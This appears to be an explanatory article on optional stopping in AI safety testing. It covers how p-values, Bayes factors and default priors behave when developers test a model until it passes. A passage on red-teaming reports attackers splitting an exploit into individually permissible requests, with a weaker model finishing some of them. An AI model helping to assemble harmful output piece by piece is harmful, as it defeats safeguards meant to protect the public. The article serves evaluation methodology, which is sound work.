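# Testing an AI model until it passes: optional stopping, Bayes factors and false safety claims

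## What does it mean to test a model until it passes?

Optional stopping is the practice of deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far. Statisticians first argued about it in clinical trials, where doctors want to stop as soon as one treatment looks better. It matters for AI safety because developers test a model many times before release and can usually run another round. A developer who stops as soon as the results look good may release a model because of lucky results. How often that happens depends partly on the statistical method used to turn results into a claim. Some statisticians think optional stopping doesn't affect Bayesian methods, while others say this depends on the analyst's assumptions.

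### Three kinds of safety test

Much safety testing produces pass/fail data. An evaluator sends the model a prompt, and a person or another model grades the response. A failure is a prompt or attempt on which the model does the harmful thing being tested for, and a clean run is a series of prompts with no failures. The failure rate is the long-run share of prompts or attempts that are failures. The evaluator can't observe this rate directly and has to infer it from a limited number of prompts.

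The simplest design tests the model on a set of prompts. A capability evaluation measures how well the model performs certain tasks. When the tasks are dangerous, such as writing a working cyberattack, solving one counts as a failure here. A refusal evaluation measures how often the model declines harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a refusal evaluation with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's message), and to 99.53% in the company's consumer app. Its failure rate was therefore about 5.3% in the first setting and 0.5% in the second. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws the general lesson that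 a harm rate does not depend on the model alone. Changing the prompting procedure or the scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes red-team testing in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". The attackers, who may be people or programs, do not simply work through a list. Trajectory Labs, a contractor for Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It got no complete working exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that company policy permitted one outright, and that in the other ten the attackers had split the task into requests that were each permissible. In four of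 those ten sessions, a weaker second model helped to finish the exploit. Whether these candidate breaks count as failures depends on how failure is defined, which has to be settled before any statistics are calculated.

An A/B comparison runs two models on the same test. The name comes from web companies, which show two versions of a page to different visitors and compare the results. On Anthropic's refusal test without a system prompt, the earlier model Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% of the requests, somewhat more than Fable 5.1.

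### Two kinds of claim

According to Kaur, developers compare their results with either an established threshold or an earlier model. A threshold claim is that a model's failure rate is below a stated limit, and a no-regression claim is that a new model fails no more often than the old one.

A model can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the other. Fable 5.1's failure rate of about 5.3% would meet a threshold of 10%, but it would still be a regression from Opus 5's 3.7%. A new model can also improve on a bad predecessor and still fail far too often for release. Statistically, a threshold claim compares one unknown rate with a fixed number, whereas a no-regression claim compares two unknown rates, and the analyst has to make some assumption about the old model's rate even though only the difference is of interest.

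OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains no-regression claims of this sort. OpenAI states that Astra performed "on par with or better than" its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all its safety evaluations, and that a drop on one category of image prompts, hate, "is not statistically significant". But a test with few prompts can miss a real regression, so the lack of significance doesn't show that there was none. Threshold claims are difficult to test statistically because companies often word the thresholds as capabilities. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological risk concerns whether a model can functionally replace rare expert talent. Statistics can address such a claim only after someone chooses a test and sets a number for the tolerable rate.

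### Four ways of testing until a pass

The simplest way to test a model until it passes is to extend one run. An evaluator sends the model 50 prompts, sees more failures than the limit allows, sends the same model another 50 from the same source, and counts all 100.

A developer can choose when a red-team campaign ends. If it ends before the attackers find a failure, the record is clean, even though another week might have revealed one. OpenAI makes the result's dependence on the attacker's effort explicit in one of its tests, which gives an automated attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance on all of them.

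A developer can also repeat a whole run and report the good one, which is a form of selective reporting.

Finally, the developer can change the model between runs. This is ordinary engineering, and developers should fix the flaws they find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a programme of testing, red-teaming and remediation, followed by regression tests to make sure that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds no longer work. The practice becomes doubtful when the developer reports the last, successful test as if it had been the only one. Evaluators can also change the test. Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated attack test and added seven, then reran it on three earlier models along with the new one, which keeps the comparison fair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who refine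 their procedure between runs to document what they changed in every iteration, why they changed it, and how the results changed.

Strictly speaking, only extending a single run counts as optional stopping. The mathematical theory assumes that the data come in one stream from an unchanging source, that all of the data are analysed, and that the tester chooses only when to stop. Red-teaming may not fit the assumption of an unchanging source, because red-teamers learn from earlier attempts and their five-thousandth attack may not have the same chance of success as their fifth. Reporting only the best of several runs leaves out data. After a patch, the earlier results come from a different version of the model. A statistical method can therefore handle optional stopping correctly and still give no protection against discarded runs.

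### Why repeated looks spoil a p-value

The traditional tool for such claims is the p-value, which is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the observed ones if a null hypothesis is true. In a safety test, the null hypothesis might be that the model fails on 5% of prompts or more. If the p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, conventionally 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and claims that the failure rate is lower. If the model is in fact unsafe, a tester who looks at the data only once will make this false claim at most 5% of the time.

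Each further look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), for pass/fail data and for two kinds of continuous measurement. They found that the error is noticeable after only a few tests, with five looks at a nominal 5% level giving a false positive about 14% of the time. Five tests on entirely separate data would give 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Repeated looks give a lower figure because each one includes the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

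The false positive rate grows with the number of looks at the data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives 8% for two looks, 19% for ten, 37% for a hundred and 53% for a thousand, all for equally spaced tests of two treatments that do not differ. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is eventually certain. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) contains the same warning for A/B tests, web experiments that companies watch continuously. The problem also affects pass/fail data. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a tester checked the results of a fair coin after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, and wrongly declared the coin biased in 16.5% of 10,000 repetitions.

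The same thing happens with a threshold claim. Suppose a model fails on exactly 5% of prompts, and the tester wants to claim that the rate is below 5%. The probability of no failures in 59 prompts is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so a clean run is just significant at the 5% significance level. If the run contains a failure, the tester adds 34 prompts, because one failure in 93 would also be significant, and so on up to 181 prompts. Each row below is a valid test by itself.

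| Prompts so far | Failures allowed | Chance of first passing here | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 1.1% | 11.7% |

The tester's real error rate is more than twice the advertised one, and no data have gone missing. Every prompt is in the count.

A tester can correct for repeated looks by demanding stronger evidence at each one. Pocock calculates that five looks require a p-value threshold of 0.0158 at each look to keep the overall error at 5%. Pocock's example is a trial of two drug combinations against lymphoma. At the fifth analysis, the difference in tumour response had a p-value between 0.0158 and 0.05, so it did not count as significant. But the tester must fix the number of looks in advance, and a developer who decides from day to day whether to run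 another batch has no such number. The correction also has the odd consequence that two testers with identical data can reach different verdicts because one of them had planned to look more often.

### Bayes factors

Bayesian statistics starts from the data in hand. The likelihood of a failure rate is the probability that the observed data would have if that rate were the true one. For 50 clean prompts, and assuming that the prompts are independent of one another, the likelihood of a 1% failure rate is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. For a 5% failure rate it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. The ratio is

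(0.99 / 0.95)⁵⁰ ≈ 7.9,

so the clean run is about 7.9 times likelier at a failure rate of 1% than at 5%.

The ratio does not yet tell anyone how probable it is that the rate is 1%. For that the analyst needs a prior, the probability distribution over the unknown rate before the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution after the data. With two hypotheses the theorem takes a short form:

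posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The posterior odds are the probability of one hypothesis given the data, divided by the probability of the other given the same data. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, here 7.9. An analyst who began by thinking 1% and 5% equally probable now has odds of 7.9 to 1 for the lower rate, or a probability of 89%. A more suspicious analyst, who began with odds of 4 to 1 for the higher rate, ends with odds of about 2 to 1 for the lower.

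A failure is five times as likely at a 5% failure rate as at 1%, so it divides the Bayes factor by five, and it takes about 39 more clean prompts to make up for it. The strength of the evidence from a clean run also depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Kaur applies the same formula to a benchmark of 520 prompts and finds that a clean run is only about 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is hardly evidence for the lower rate.

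Real claims rarely compare two exact rates. "Below 5%" covers every rate from 0 to 5%, and its opposite covers everything above. The Bayes factor then averages the likelihood over each range, weighted by the prior, so the choice of prior starts to matter a great deal. Many analysts use a default prior, chosen by convention or convenience rather than to express what they believe. A common default for an unknown rate is the uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 100% as equally probable. With that prior, the same 50 clean prompts give a Bayes factor of about 241 in favour of a rate below 5%, although the data are no better than before. The factor is so large because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on failure rates such as 40% or 80%, at which 50 clean prompts would be almost impossible. Few evaluators would have taken such rates seriously for a modern model.

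These calculations don't use the number of times the tester looked at the data or what the tester planned to do. The statistician Frank Anscombe relied on this in 1963, in a review of Peter Armitage's book on sequential trials. He called sequential analysis "a hoax" and told experimenters to stop or continue as they pleased, because the interpretation should rest on "what was observed, and not what might have been observed but wasn't". Armitage (2013), in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, recalls replying that making researchers put numbers on their "usually vague prior beliefs" would not help science. Anscombe's position rests on the stopping rule principle, under which the reason for ending data collection should not change the conclusion drawn from the data. It has modern defenders. According to *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015),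 even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm as long as the experimenter uses the Bayes factor to assess significance. Other statisticians reply that this assurance is only as reliable as the prior, and that a default prior, by definition, need not represent anyone's beliefs.

After a developer has run 50 clean prompts, the Bayes factor for a failure rate of 1% against 5% is 7.9, and six more clean prompts would raise it above 10. If the developer sends six more for that reason, a p-value would need correction. Does using a Bayes factor instead remove the problem?

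## Why does the stopping rule drop out of a Bayesian calculation?

After 56 clean prompts, the Bayes factor for a 1% failure rate against 5% is about 10.1, whether the developer planned all 56 from the start or added the last six to get above 10. In that sense a Bayes factor needs no correction for optional stopping. But statisticians who say that Bayesian methods handle optional stopping mean several different things, some of which need stronger assumptions than others.

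### How the stopping rule cancels

Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate θ, the prompts are independent, and an evaluator sees s failures in n prompts. The probability of that exact sequence of passes and failures is θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The evaluator also made a series of decisions, to carry on after each of the earlier prompts and to stop after the last one. Including those decisions gives

P(results and decisions, given θ) = θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ × q,

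where q is the probability of the decisions given the results. If the evaluator follows a strict rule, such as stopping at the third failure, q is 1 for every sequence that fits the rule. If the evaluator tosses a coin after each prompt to decide whether to go on, q is ½ⁿ. Either way, the evaluator can't see θ and has only the results to go on, so q is the same number for every value of θ. Bayes' theorem uses only the way the probability of the data changes from one value of θ to another, and a factor that stays constant cancels. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give an even shorter argument for strict rules: the results already imply that the test stopped where it did, so learning that it stopped adds nothing.

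P-values, by contrast, depend on the stopping rule. Suppose a model fails 3 times in 12 trials, and the null hypothesis is that it fails half the time. If the tester planned 12 trials, the results at least as favourable to the model are those with three failures or fewer. These make up 299 of the 4,096 equally likely sequences, so the one-sided p-value is 0.073. If the tester planned to stop at the third failure, the results at least as favourable are those in which the third failure comes on the twelfth trial or later, which requires two failures or fewer in the first 11 trials. This happens in 67 of 2,048 sequences, so the p-value is 0.033, and the same 12 results are significant at the 5% level only under this second plan.

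If θ is the failure rate, the likelihood of three failures in 12 trials is 220 × θ³(1 − θ)⁹ under the plan to run 12 trials and 55 × θ³(1 − θ)⁹ under the plan to stop at the third failure. The constants 220 and 55 count the possible orders of passes and failures, and the second is smaller because the last trial has to be a failure. Neither depends on θ, so both cancel when the posterior is normalized. With a uniform prior, both plans give a posterior mean of 28.6% and a 95.4% probability that the failure rate is below one half.

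### The stopping rule principle and its critics

The idea that conclusions shouldn't depend on the stopping rule is older than most of the Bayesian work that now relies on it. Hendriksen and colleagues trace this stopping rule principle to the British statistician George Barnard, who probably first stated it in papers of 1947 and 1949. Leonard Savage, who later became a leading Bayesian, thought it "so patently wrong" in 1952. As Error Statistics' *Barnard's Birthday* (2013) points out, Savage never addressed the concerns that must have led him to that first judgement.

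Dennis Lindley gave an informal proof for particular models in 1957. In a passage quoted in Rouder's *Optional stopping* (2014), Lindley wrote that an experimenter could go on sampling until the Bayes factor reached a chosen level, and that this would be "irrelevant to a Bayesian". By 1963 Savage had changed his mind, and in an article for psychologists he, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman called it "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or disproven". *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) connected the stopping rule principle to the broader likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the information the data provide about the unknown quantity. The two likelihoods in the 12-trial example are proportional, so anyone who accepts the likelihood principle has to draw the same conclusion from both.

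Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it errs over many repetitions, accept the algebra but deny that the likelihood is all that matters. *Error Statistics* (2025) defends their view that the real significance level of a sequential trial is the probability of finding a nominally significant result at any point up to the stop. On this view, a tester should allow for this both in designing the trial and in reporting its result. *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments* (1999) takes a middle position, that the stopping rule plays no part in analysing the data but matters beforehand, in judging how well a planned experiment will separate the hypotheses. By that standard, some optional stopping rules are unacceptable to Bayesians too.

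Defenders of the stopping rule principle find it unnatural to adjust for why data collection stopped. Bayesian Spectacles' *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* compares the statistician to a detective, who never adjusts the evidence for the reason the investigation ended, and adds that "the only organisms who seem to care about stopping rules are frequentist statisticians". The comparison works for someone who keeps all the evidence and wants to know what to believe about one case. But a regulator who has to approve a testing procedure also needs to know how often it would let an unsafe model through.

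### Three meanings of "handles optional stopping"

Hendriksen and colleagues found that authors were using the same phrase for three separate properties.

- **Stopping-rule independence:** the posterior odds computed from a given set of data are the same whichever stopping rule produced it.
- **Calibration:** the posterior odds are right on average. Among all tests that end with odds of 10 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis is true ten times as often as its rival.
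- **Frequentist error control:** the probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis stays below a stated level, however the tester decides to stop.

The cancellation proves only that, given the data, the odds do not depend on the stopping rule. This is a weak property, because a worthless method that always reported odds of 10 to 1 would also have it. Whether the odds can be trusted is a matter of calibration and error control, which need separate proofs.

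### Calibration

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) explains calibration using a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, and so on. Bayesian odds pass this test even when the tester has deliberately waited for them to look good. This isn't obvious, but the proof takes only a few lines.

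Take two hypotheses, H₁ and H₀, with prior odds of 1 to 1, so that the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor. Now collect every possible sequence of results at which the test would stop with a Bayes factor of exactly c. By the definition of a Bayes factor, each of these sequences is c times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Adding them up gives

P(stop with Bayes factor c, given H₁)
= sum of P(sequence, given H₁)
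= sum of c × P(sequence, given H₀)
= c × P(stop with Bayes factor c, given H₀).

With even prior odds, a test that ends with a Bayes factor of c is therefore c times as likely to have come from H₁ as from H₀. The stopping rule determines which sequences are in the sum, but it can't change the ratio for any of them. For other prior odds, the posterior odds are c times the prior odds.

When a hypothesis covers many failure rates, these probabilities are averages over the prior. The proof therefore establishes only prior calibration, which means that the odds are right on average when the true rate is drawn from the prior, but not necessarily at each fixed rate.

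Rouder, a psychologist, demonstrated calibration by simulation. The null hypothesis was that the measurements had a mean of 0, and the alternative was that they had a mean of 0.4 standard deviations. Rouder first simulated 20,000 ten-measurement experiments under each hypothesis and selected those with posterior odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the null. Of these, 3,072 came from the null and 858 from the alternative, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

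Rouder then added optional stopping. Each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until it had 25 measurements. About 58% of the experiments reached 10 to 1, and the final odds clustered around that value in both directions. At every level of the odds, the ratio of experiments from the two hypotheses still matched the odds to within simulation error. The ratio also matched when experiments stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, a rule that raised the p-value's false positive rate from 5% to 11.5%.

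Rouder did not give a formal proof. Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) gave one in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* for the web experiments they worked on at Microsoft. They also ran a simulation that shows how calibration differs from error control. Half of their 100,000 simulated tests had no effect and half had a small one, and they declared an effect when the Bayes factor reached 9. Because the prior odds were even, a Bayes factor of 9 gave posterior odds of 9 to 1, which imply a 10% chance that the declared effect does not exist.

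| | One look, after 100 observations | Stop as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 9 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among tests with no effect | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Detections among tests with a real effect | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| Share of declared effects that were false | 3.7% | 9% |

Optional stopping more than tripled the false positive rate. It also produced more true detections, so the share of declared effects that were false stayed under 10%, as calibration requires. Tests averaged about 55 observations instead of 100. A frequentist can see a serious problem in the top row even if a Bayesian finds nothing wrong with the bottom one.

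The 9% also depends on the even split between tests with and without an effect. If nine tests in ten had no effect, about 47% of the declared effects would be false at the same error and detection rates. The theorem still holds, because the right prior odds would then be 1 to 9 and the tester would need a Bayes factor of 81 to reach posterior odds of 9 to 1. But a developer who reports a Bayes factor without defending prior odds hasn't told the reader how often such a claim is wrong.

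### What the critics showed

Rouder was replying to two groups of psychologists, including Yu and colleagues, who had simulated common stopping habits and found that they distorted the distribution of Bayes factors. Yu and colleagues concluded that nobody could interpret a Bayes factor computed from old data without knowing how the original researchers had decided to stop. Rouder answered that the distortion is real but harmless, because calibration concerns the ratio at each value of the odds, not how often each value turns up. The proof above confirms this, at least when the prior is right.

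Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, made a more careful objection. They accept that the Bayesian interpretation stays correct under any stopping rule, but they worry about how easily an experimenter can obtain a desired result. In one example, the two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 75% of the time and that it lands heads 25% of the time. The real coin is fair, so neither hypothesis is true, and the Bayes factor fluctuates widely. An experimenter willing to toss the coin up to 100,000 times is almost certain to reach odds of 10 to 1 for whichever hypothesis they prefer. Even if the real coin lands heads 55% of the time, which is closer to 75%, an experimenter who prefers the 25% hypothesis succeeds more than half the time.

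The same thing can happen in a safety test. Suppose the Bayes factor compares a failure rate of 1% with one of 5%. Each clean prompt multiplies it by about 1.04, and each failure divides it by five. At a true failure rate of about 2.5% these effects balance, so the Bayes factor moves up and down with no trend. A developer can then keep testing until there is strong evidence for 1% over 5%, even though the true rate is about 2.5%.

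Rouder replies that when both models are badly wrong, the odds between them contain no useful information, with or without optional stopping. That is correct, but it won't help a reader of a safety report who can't know that the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. Bayesian Spectacles also acknowledges the problem, using the example of a test of whether an effect is positive or negative when it is exactly zero. Its remedy is to include the true value among the hypotheses, and the Bayes factor then moves steadily towards it. For a failure rate, that means using a prior that gives some weight to every plausible value.

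### Ville's inequality

Bayes factors do offer a frequentist guarantee in one important case. If a single, fully specified null hypothesis is true, then

P(the Bayes factor against the null ever reaches k) ≤ 1/k.

This is Ville's inequality. It is useful because the limit holds however long the test runs and however often the tester looks.

The reason is that, under the null, a Bayes factor behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose the null is a failure rate of exactly 5% and the alternative is 1%. The next prompt is clean with probability 0.95, which multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.99/0.95. It is a failure with probability 0.05, which multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.01/0.05. The average multiplier is

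0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.

The Bayes factor starts at 1, and its average stays at 1 under any rule for stopping within a fixed maximum number of prompts. If the tester stops as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 10, this can happen in at most a tenth of tests. The Bayes factor is never negative, so a higher rate would push its average above 1. Sanborn and Hills compare this to a budget of one unit, of which each outcome uses up its probability times its Bayes factor. The argument works for any maximum, however large, so the limit also covers a test with no maximum.

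If a model fails on exactly 5% of prompts, a developer who sends it 56 prompts and checks the result once has a 5.7% chance of getting a Bayes factor above 10. If the developer can keep testing forever, the chance rises to between 9.6% and 10%. Repeated looks still increase the error, but only up to a limit, whereas a developer who waits for a significant p-value will eventually get one. Edwards, Lindman and Savage described the same guarantee in terms of posterior probability. Someone who tries to push the probability of a true hypothesis down to 1% will fail "99 times out of 100", no matter how much data they collect.

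The guarantee holds in full only when the null is one exact rate. In a threshold claim the null is a range, such as every failure rate of 5% or more, and the inequality then holds only on average over the prior within that range. Under the uniform prior, 50 clean prompts give a Bayes factor of about 241, so the average chance that an unsafe model produces such a result is at most about 0.4%. But a model that fails on exactly 5% of prompts produces 50 clean prompts 7.7% of the time. The average is low only because the uniform prior gives most of its weight to much worse models.

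Hendriksen and colleagues call this weaker guarantee "semi-frequentist". They consider stopping-rule independence and calibration reasonable checks for exploratory work, but advise caution when decisions about money or health depend on the result. They argue that most researchers would then want the error limit to hold for every possibility the null allows. Deciding whether to release a model is clearly one of those cases.

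### When it is safe to ignore the stopping rule

These results assume that the analyst uses every observation up to the stopping point and that the decision to stop doesn't depend on later ones. Deng and colleagues give the example of a team that finishes its test, looks back over the interim results, and reports the most favourable. A developer who sends 500 prompts and then reports the Bayes factor from the first 200 alone has done the same thing, because the choice of 200 relied on 300 results that are missing from the calculation. The observations can be dependent, as long as the analyst calculates the probability of the whole sequence correctly.

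The tester's decision to stop must also not depend on private information about the failure rate. Edwards and colleagues illustrated this with a researcher who tries to count the lions drinking at a watering hole but leaves because lions chase them away. The recorded count is zero, but the reason for leaving is good evidence that there are lions. In such cases, q depends on θ and does not cancel.

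For example, suppose worrying results in an unreported internal trial influence when a developer ends the official test. The probability that it stops after 50 clean prompts is 80% if the model's true failure rate is 5%, but only 40% if the true rate is 1%. Stopping is then twice as likely for the worse model, so the Bayes factor of 7.9 in favor of the lower rate should fall to 3.9. An outsider who sees only the 50 clean prompts can't make this correction. No correction is needed if the developer stops because the budget has run out, as long as the budget's size is unrelated to how safe the model is.

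Finally, the analyst has to fix the prior in advance, without reference to the stopping rule. This is easy if the prior expresses a real belief about the failure rate, since a plan to stop at the third failure gives no reason to think the model is safer. Default priors don't always meet this condition. De Heide and Grünwald point out that Jeffreys' prior, a common default for pass/fail data, takes a different form when the number of trials depends on the results. An analyst who uses Jeffreys' prior therefore has to know the stopping rule before working out the prior, and the rule then affects the posterior.

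## Which default priors keep this protection, and which lose it?

Other default priors besides Jeffreys' also depend on how a test is run. De Heide and Grünwald sorted the defaults behind several common Bayes factor tests into three types. Optional stopping does no harm with type 0 priors. With type I priors, the posterior odds stay right on average but can be badly wrong at the true parameter value. Type II priors depend on the design, the data or the stopping rule, so an analyst who stops early may not know which prior to use.

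### Prior calibration and strong calibration

The proof that posterior odds are calibrated concerns an average over the prior. A simulation can reproduce this average by drawing a true value from the prior, generating data from it, calculating the odds, and repeating this thousands of times. Some readers of an early draft of de Heide and Grünwald's article thought this was meaningless, because a real experiment has one true value that nobody draws from a prior. De Heide and Grünwald disagree. Drawing values is just a way to calculate the average, which is informative if the prior expresses what the analyst believes. But an analyst who uses a prior because the software supplies it has little reason to care about an average over that prior.

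Strong calibration requires the odds to be right at each true value. Let g be a parameter that both hypotheses share. With even prior odds, Hendriksen and colleagues define strong calibration for g by the condition

P(stop with Bayes factor c, given H₁ and g) = c × P(stop with Bayes factor c, given H₀ and g),

for every possible c and every value of g. The analyst doesn't know g and calculates the Bayes factor by averaging over a prior for it, but the equation has to hold whatever g really is. If a parameter appears only in the alternative hypothesis, the corresponding check holds it at one value there and asks whether the odds still come out right.

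### Type 0: the 1/σ prior

Suppose a researcher tests whether some measurements have a mean of 0 without knowing their standard deviation, σ. Both hypotheses contain σ, which is called a nuisance parameter because the researcher has to allow for it but isn't interested in it. The usual default prior for σ is proportional to 1/σ. This prior is improper because the total area under it is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution and nobody can draw values from it. An improper prior has an arbitrary scale, so if it appeared in only one hypothesis, the analyst could give the Bayes factor any value by multiplying the prior by a constant. Here it appears in both hypotheses, so the constant cancels.

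De Heide and Grünwald simulated this test with σ fixed at various values, stopping when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The odds were right at every value of σ they tried, because the 1/σ prior gives exactly the Bayes factor one would calculate from the ratios between measurements alone, such as the second divided by the first. The probabilities of these ratios don't depend on σ, just as they don't depend on whether the researcher measures in metres or centimetres. A slightly different prior, such as 1/σ², doesn't give the same Bayes factor as the ratios alone.

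Mathematicians call priors that work this way right Haar priors. Hendriksen and colleagues proved strong calibration for them in general, provided the stopping rule does not depend on the units either. A researcher may stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20, because that happens sooner when σ is large.

De Heide and Grünwald suspect, but haven't proved, that right Haar priors are the only type 0 priors. They also state that no type 0 prior exists for the parameter a test is about. In a threshold claim that parameter is the failure rate, so no prior for it will make the odds right for every model.

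### Type I: the Cauchy prior

A type I prior doesn't depend on the design or the data, but it isn't strongly calibrated. De Heide and Grünwald's example is the Bayesian t-test, the default test of whether a mean differs from a given value. It uses the 1/σ prior for the standard deviation σ and a Cauchy prior for the effect size, which is the difference in means divided by σ. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but gives extreme values much more probability. The uniform prior on a failure rate is also type I.

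The simulation tests whether a new fertilizer changes the average height of wheat, which is 1 metre with the old one. De Heide and Grünwald first drew the effect size from the Cauchy prior, and the odds were right with and without optional stopping. They then fixed the mean under the alternative hypothesis at 1.3 metres, with a variance of 1, and ran 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis. With ten observations per experiment, the odds were slightly wrong. When each experiment ran until the odds reached 10 to 1 or it had 25 observations, the odds were badly wrong, and they were much too high in experiments that stopped early. Other means near 1 metre gave similar results, as did tests that compared two or more groups.

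A simpler test shows why early stopping does the damage. Suppose σ is known to be 1, the null hypothesis is a mean of 0, and the prior under the alternative is a standard normal distribution. After n observations with average x̄, the Bayes factor against the null is

exp(n²x̄² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1).

If the true mean under the alternative is 0.3, the same average is exp(0.3nx̄ − 0.045n) times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The Bayes factor is the same for x̄ and −x̄, so the real odds at a given Bayes factor are the mean of this ratio at those two values.

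| Observations when the Bayes factor is 10 | Average needed | Real odds if the true mean is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±1.24 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 10 | ±0.88 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 25 | ±0.57 | 11.8 to 1 |

To reach 10 to 1 after five observations, the average has to be above 1.2 or below −1.2. Such an average would be very surprising if the mean were 0, but almost as surprising if the mean were 0.3. The Bayes factor is large because the prior also allows for means around 1. With a fixed sample size, every experiment has the same kind of error, and the reported odds still rise steadily with the real ones. Optional stopping mixes sample sizes, and the runs that stop early have the most exaggerated odds.

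De Heide and Grünwald deliberately chose true means to which the prior gives substantial weight, including the 0.3 in this example, and they think that anyone who calls those values unreasonable has to show why. They also doubt that researchers believe the Cauchy prior. If corn grows to an average of 2 metres and σ is 1 metre, the standard Cauchy prior implies a chance of more than 1 in 20 that a new fertilizer adds 6 metres or more. A standard normal prior would put that chance at about one in a billion. Jeffreys recommended the Cauchy prior because it has useful properties in hypothesis tests, but he would have used a flat prior to estimate the same quantity. A prior that changes with the task can't simply describe what the analyst believes about that quantity.

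### Type II: priors that change with the design

The default prior in Bayesian regression, the g-prior, depends on the doses an experimenter chooses. De Heide and Grünwald describe a researcher who begins with 20 pots of wheat, each with a different dose of fertilizer, and plans to add 20 more. After three extra pots, the researcher looks at the results and considers stopping. The prior for 23 pots differs from the prior for 40, so the two priors give different posterior odds, and it isn't clear which odds should decide whether to stop.

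Choosing a prior at the time of stopping can be circular, according to a 2021 R-bloggers post, *Optional stopping with Bayes factors: possibilities and limitations*. Suppose the odds reach 10 to 1 after 23 pots, under the prior for a 40-pot experiment. If the researcher stops there, the experiment has only 23 pots and needs the prior for 23. Under that prior, the odds might have reached 10 to 1 earlier, or not yet, so the researcher should have stopped at a different point, which would have required another prior.

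If a researcher recalculates the prior at every look, nobody can check prior calibration, because nobody knows which prior to average over until the experiment ends. Using the prior for the largest possible sample throughout makes the check possible, but if more data become available later, the earlier calculations will have used the wrong prior.

### Jeffreys' prior for pass/fail data

For pass/fail data, Jeffreys' prior depends on the stopping rule itself. Jeffreys made the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the planned data would distinguish between neighbouring values of the unknown rate θ. The resulting prior is consistent in that it gives equivalent answers whether the analyst works with failure rates, odds or some other scale. One prompt supplies information of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and independent prompts add up, so for a whole test

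information = E(N) / (θ(1 − θ)),

where E(N) is the expected number of prompts. If the evaluator fixes the number at n, then E(N) = n, which doesn't depend on θ. The prior is therefore proportional to

1 / √(θ(1 − θ)).

This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution that textbooks and software usually mean by Jeffreys' prior. If the evaluator instead stops at the r-th failure, the expected number of prompts is r/θ, because rarer failures take longer to find. The information is then r/(θ²(1 − θ)), and the prior is proportional to

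1 / (θ√(1 − θ)).

This prior behaves like 1/θ near zero, so the area under it is infinite. A plan to stop at a set number of failures therefore makes a proper prior improper. De Heide and Grünwald note that the same happens with a plan to stop after three outcomes of a chosen kind in a row.

Jeffreys' prior also makes the posterior depend on the stopping plan, even when the data are the same. In the earlier example of three failures in 12 trials, it gives a posterior mean of 26.9% if the evaluator planned 12 trials and 24.0% if the evaluator planned to stop at the third failure. A uniform prior gave the same mean under both plans.

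Suppose an evaluator plans to continue until the first failure and has seen 50 clean prompts. The posterior is proportional to (1 − θ)⁵⁰ / (θ√(1 − θ)), and the area under it is still infinite near zero, so the evaluator can't calculate a posterior probability until the model fails, however many more clean prompts follow. Setting a maximum of 50 prompts makes the prior proper again, but the posterior mean after 50 clean prompts is then about 0.8%, compared with 1.0% if the evaluator had planned 50 prompts regardless of the results.

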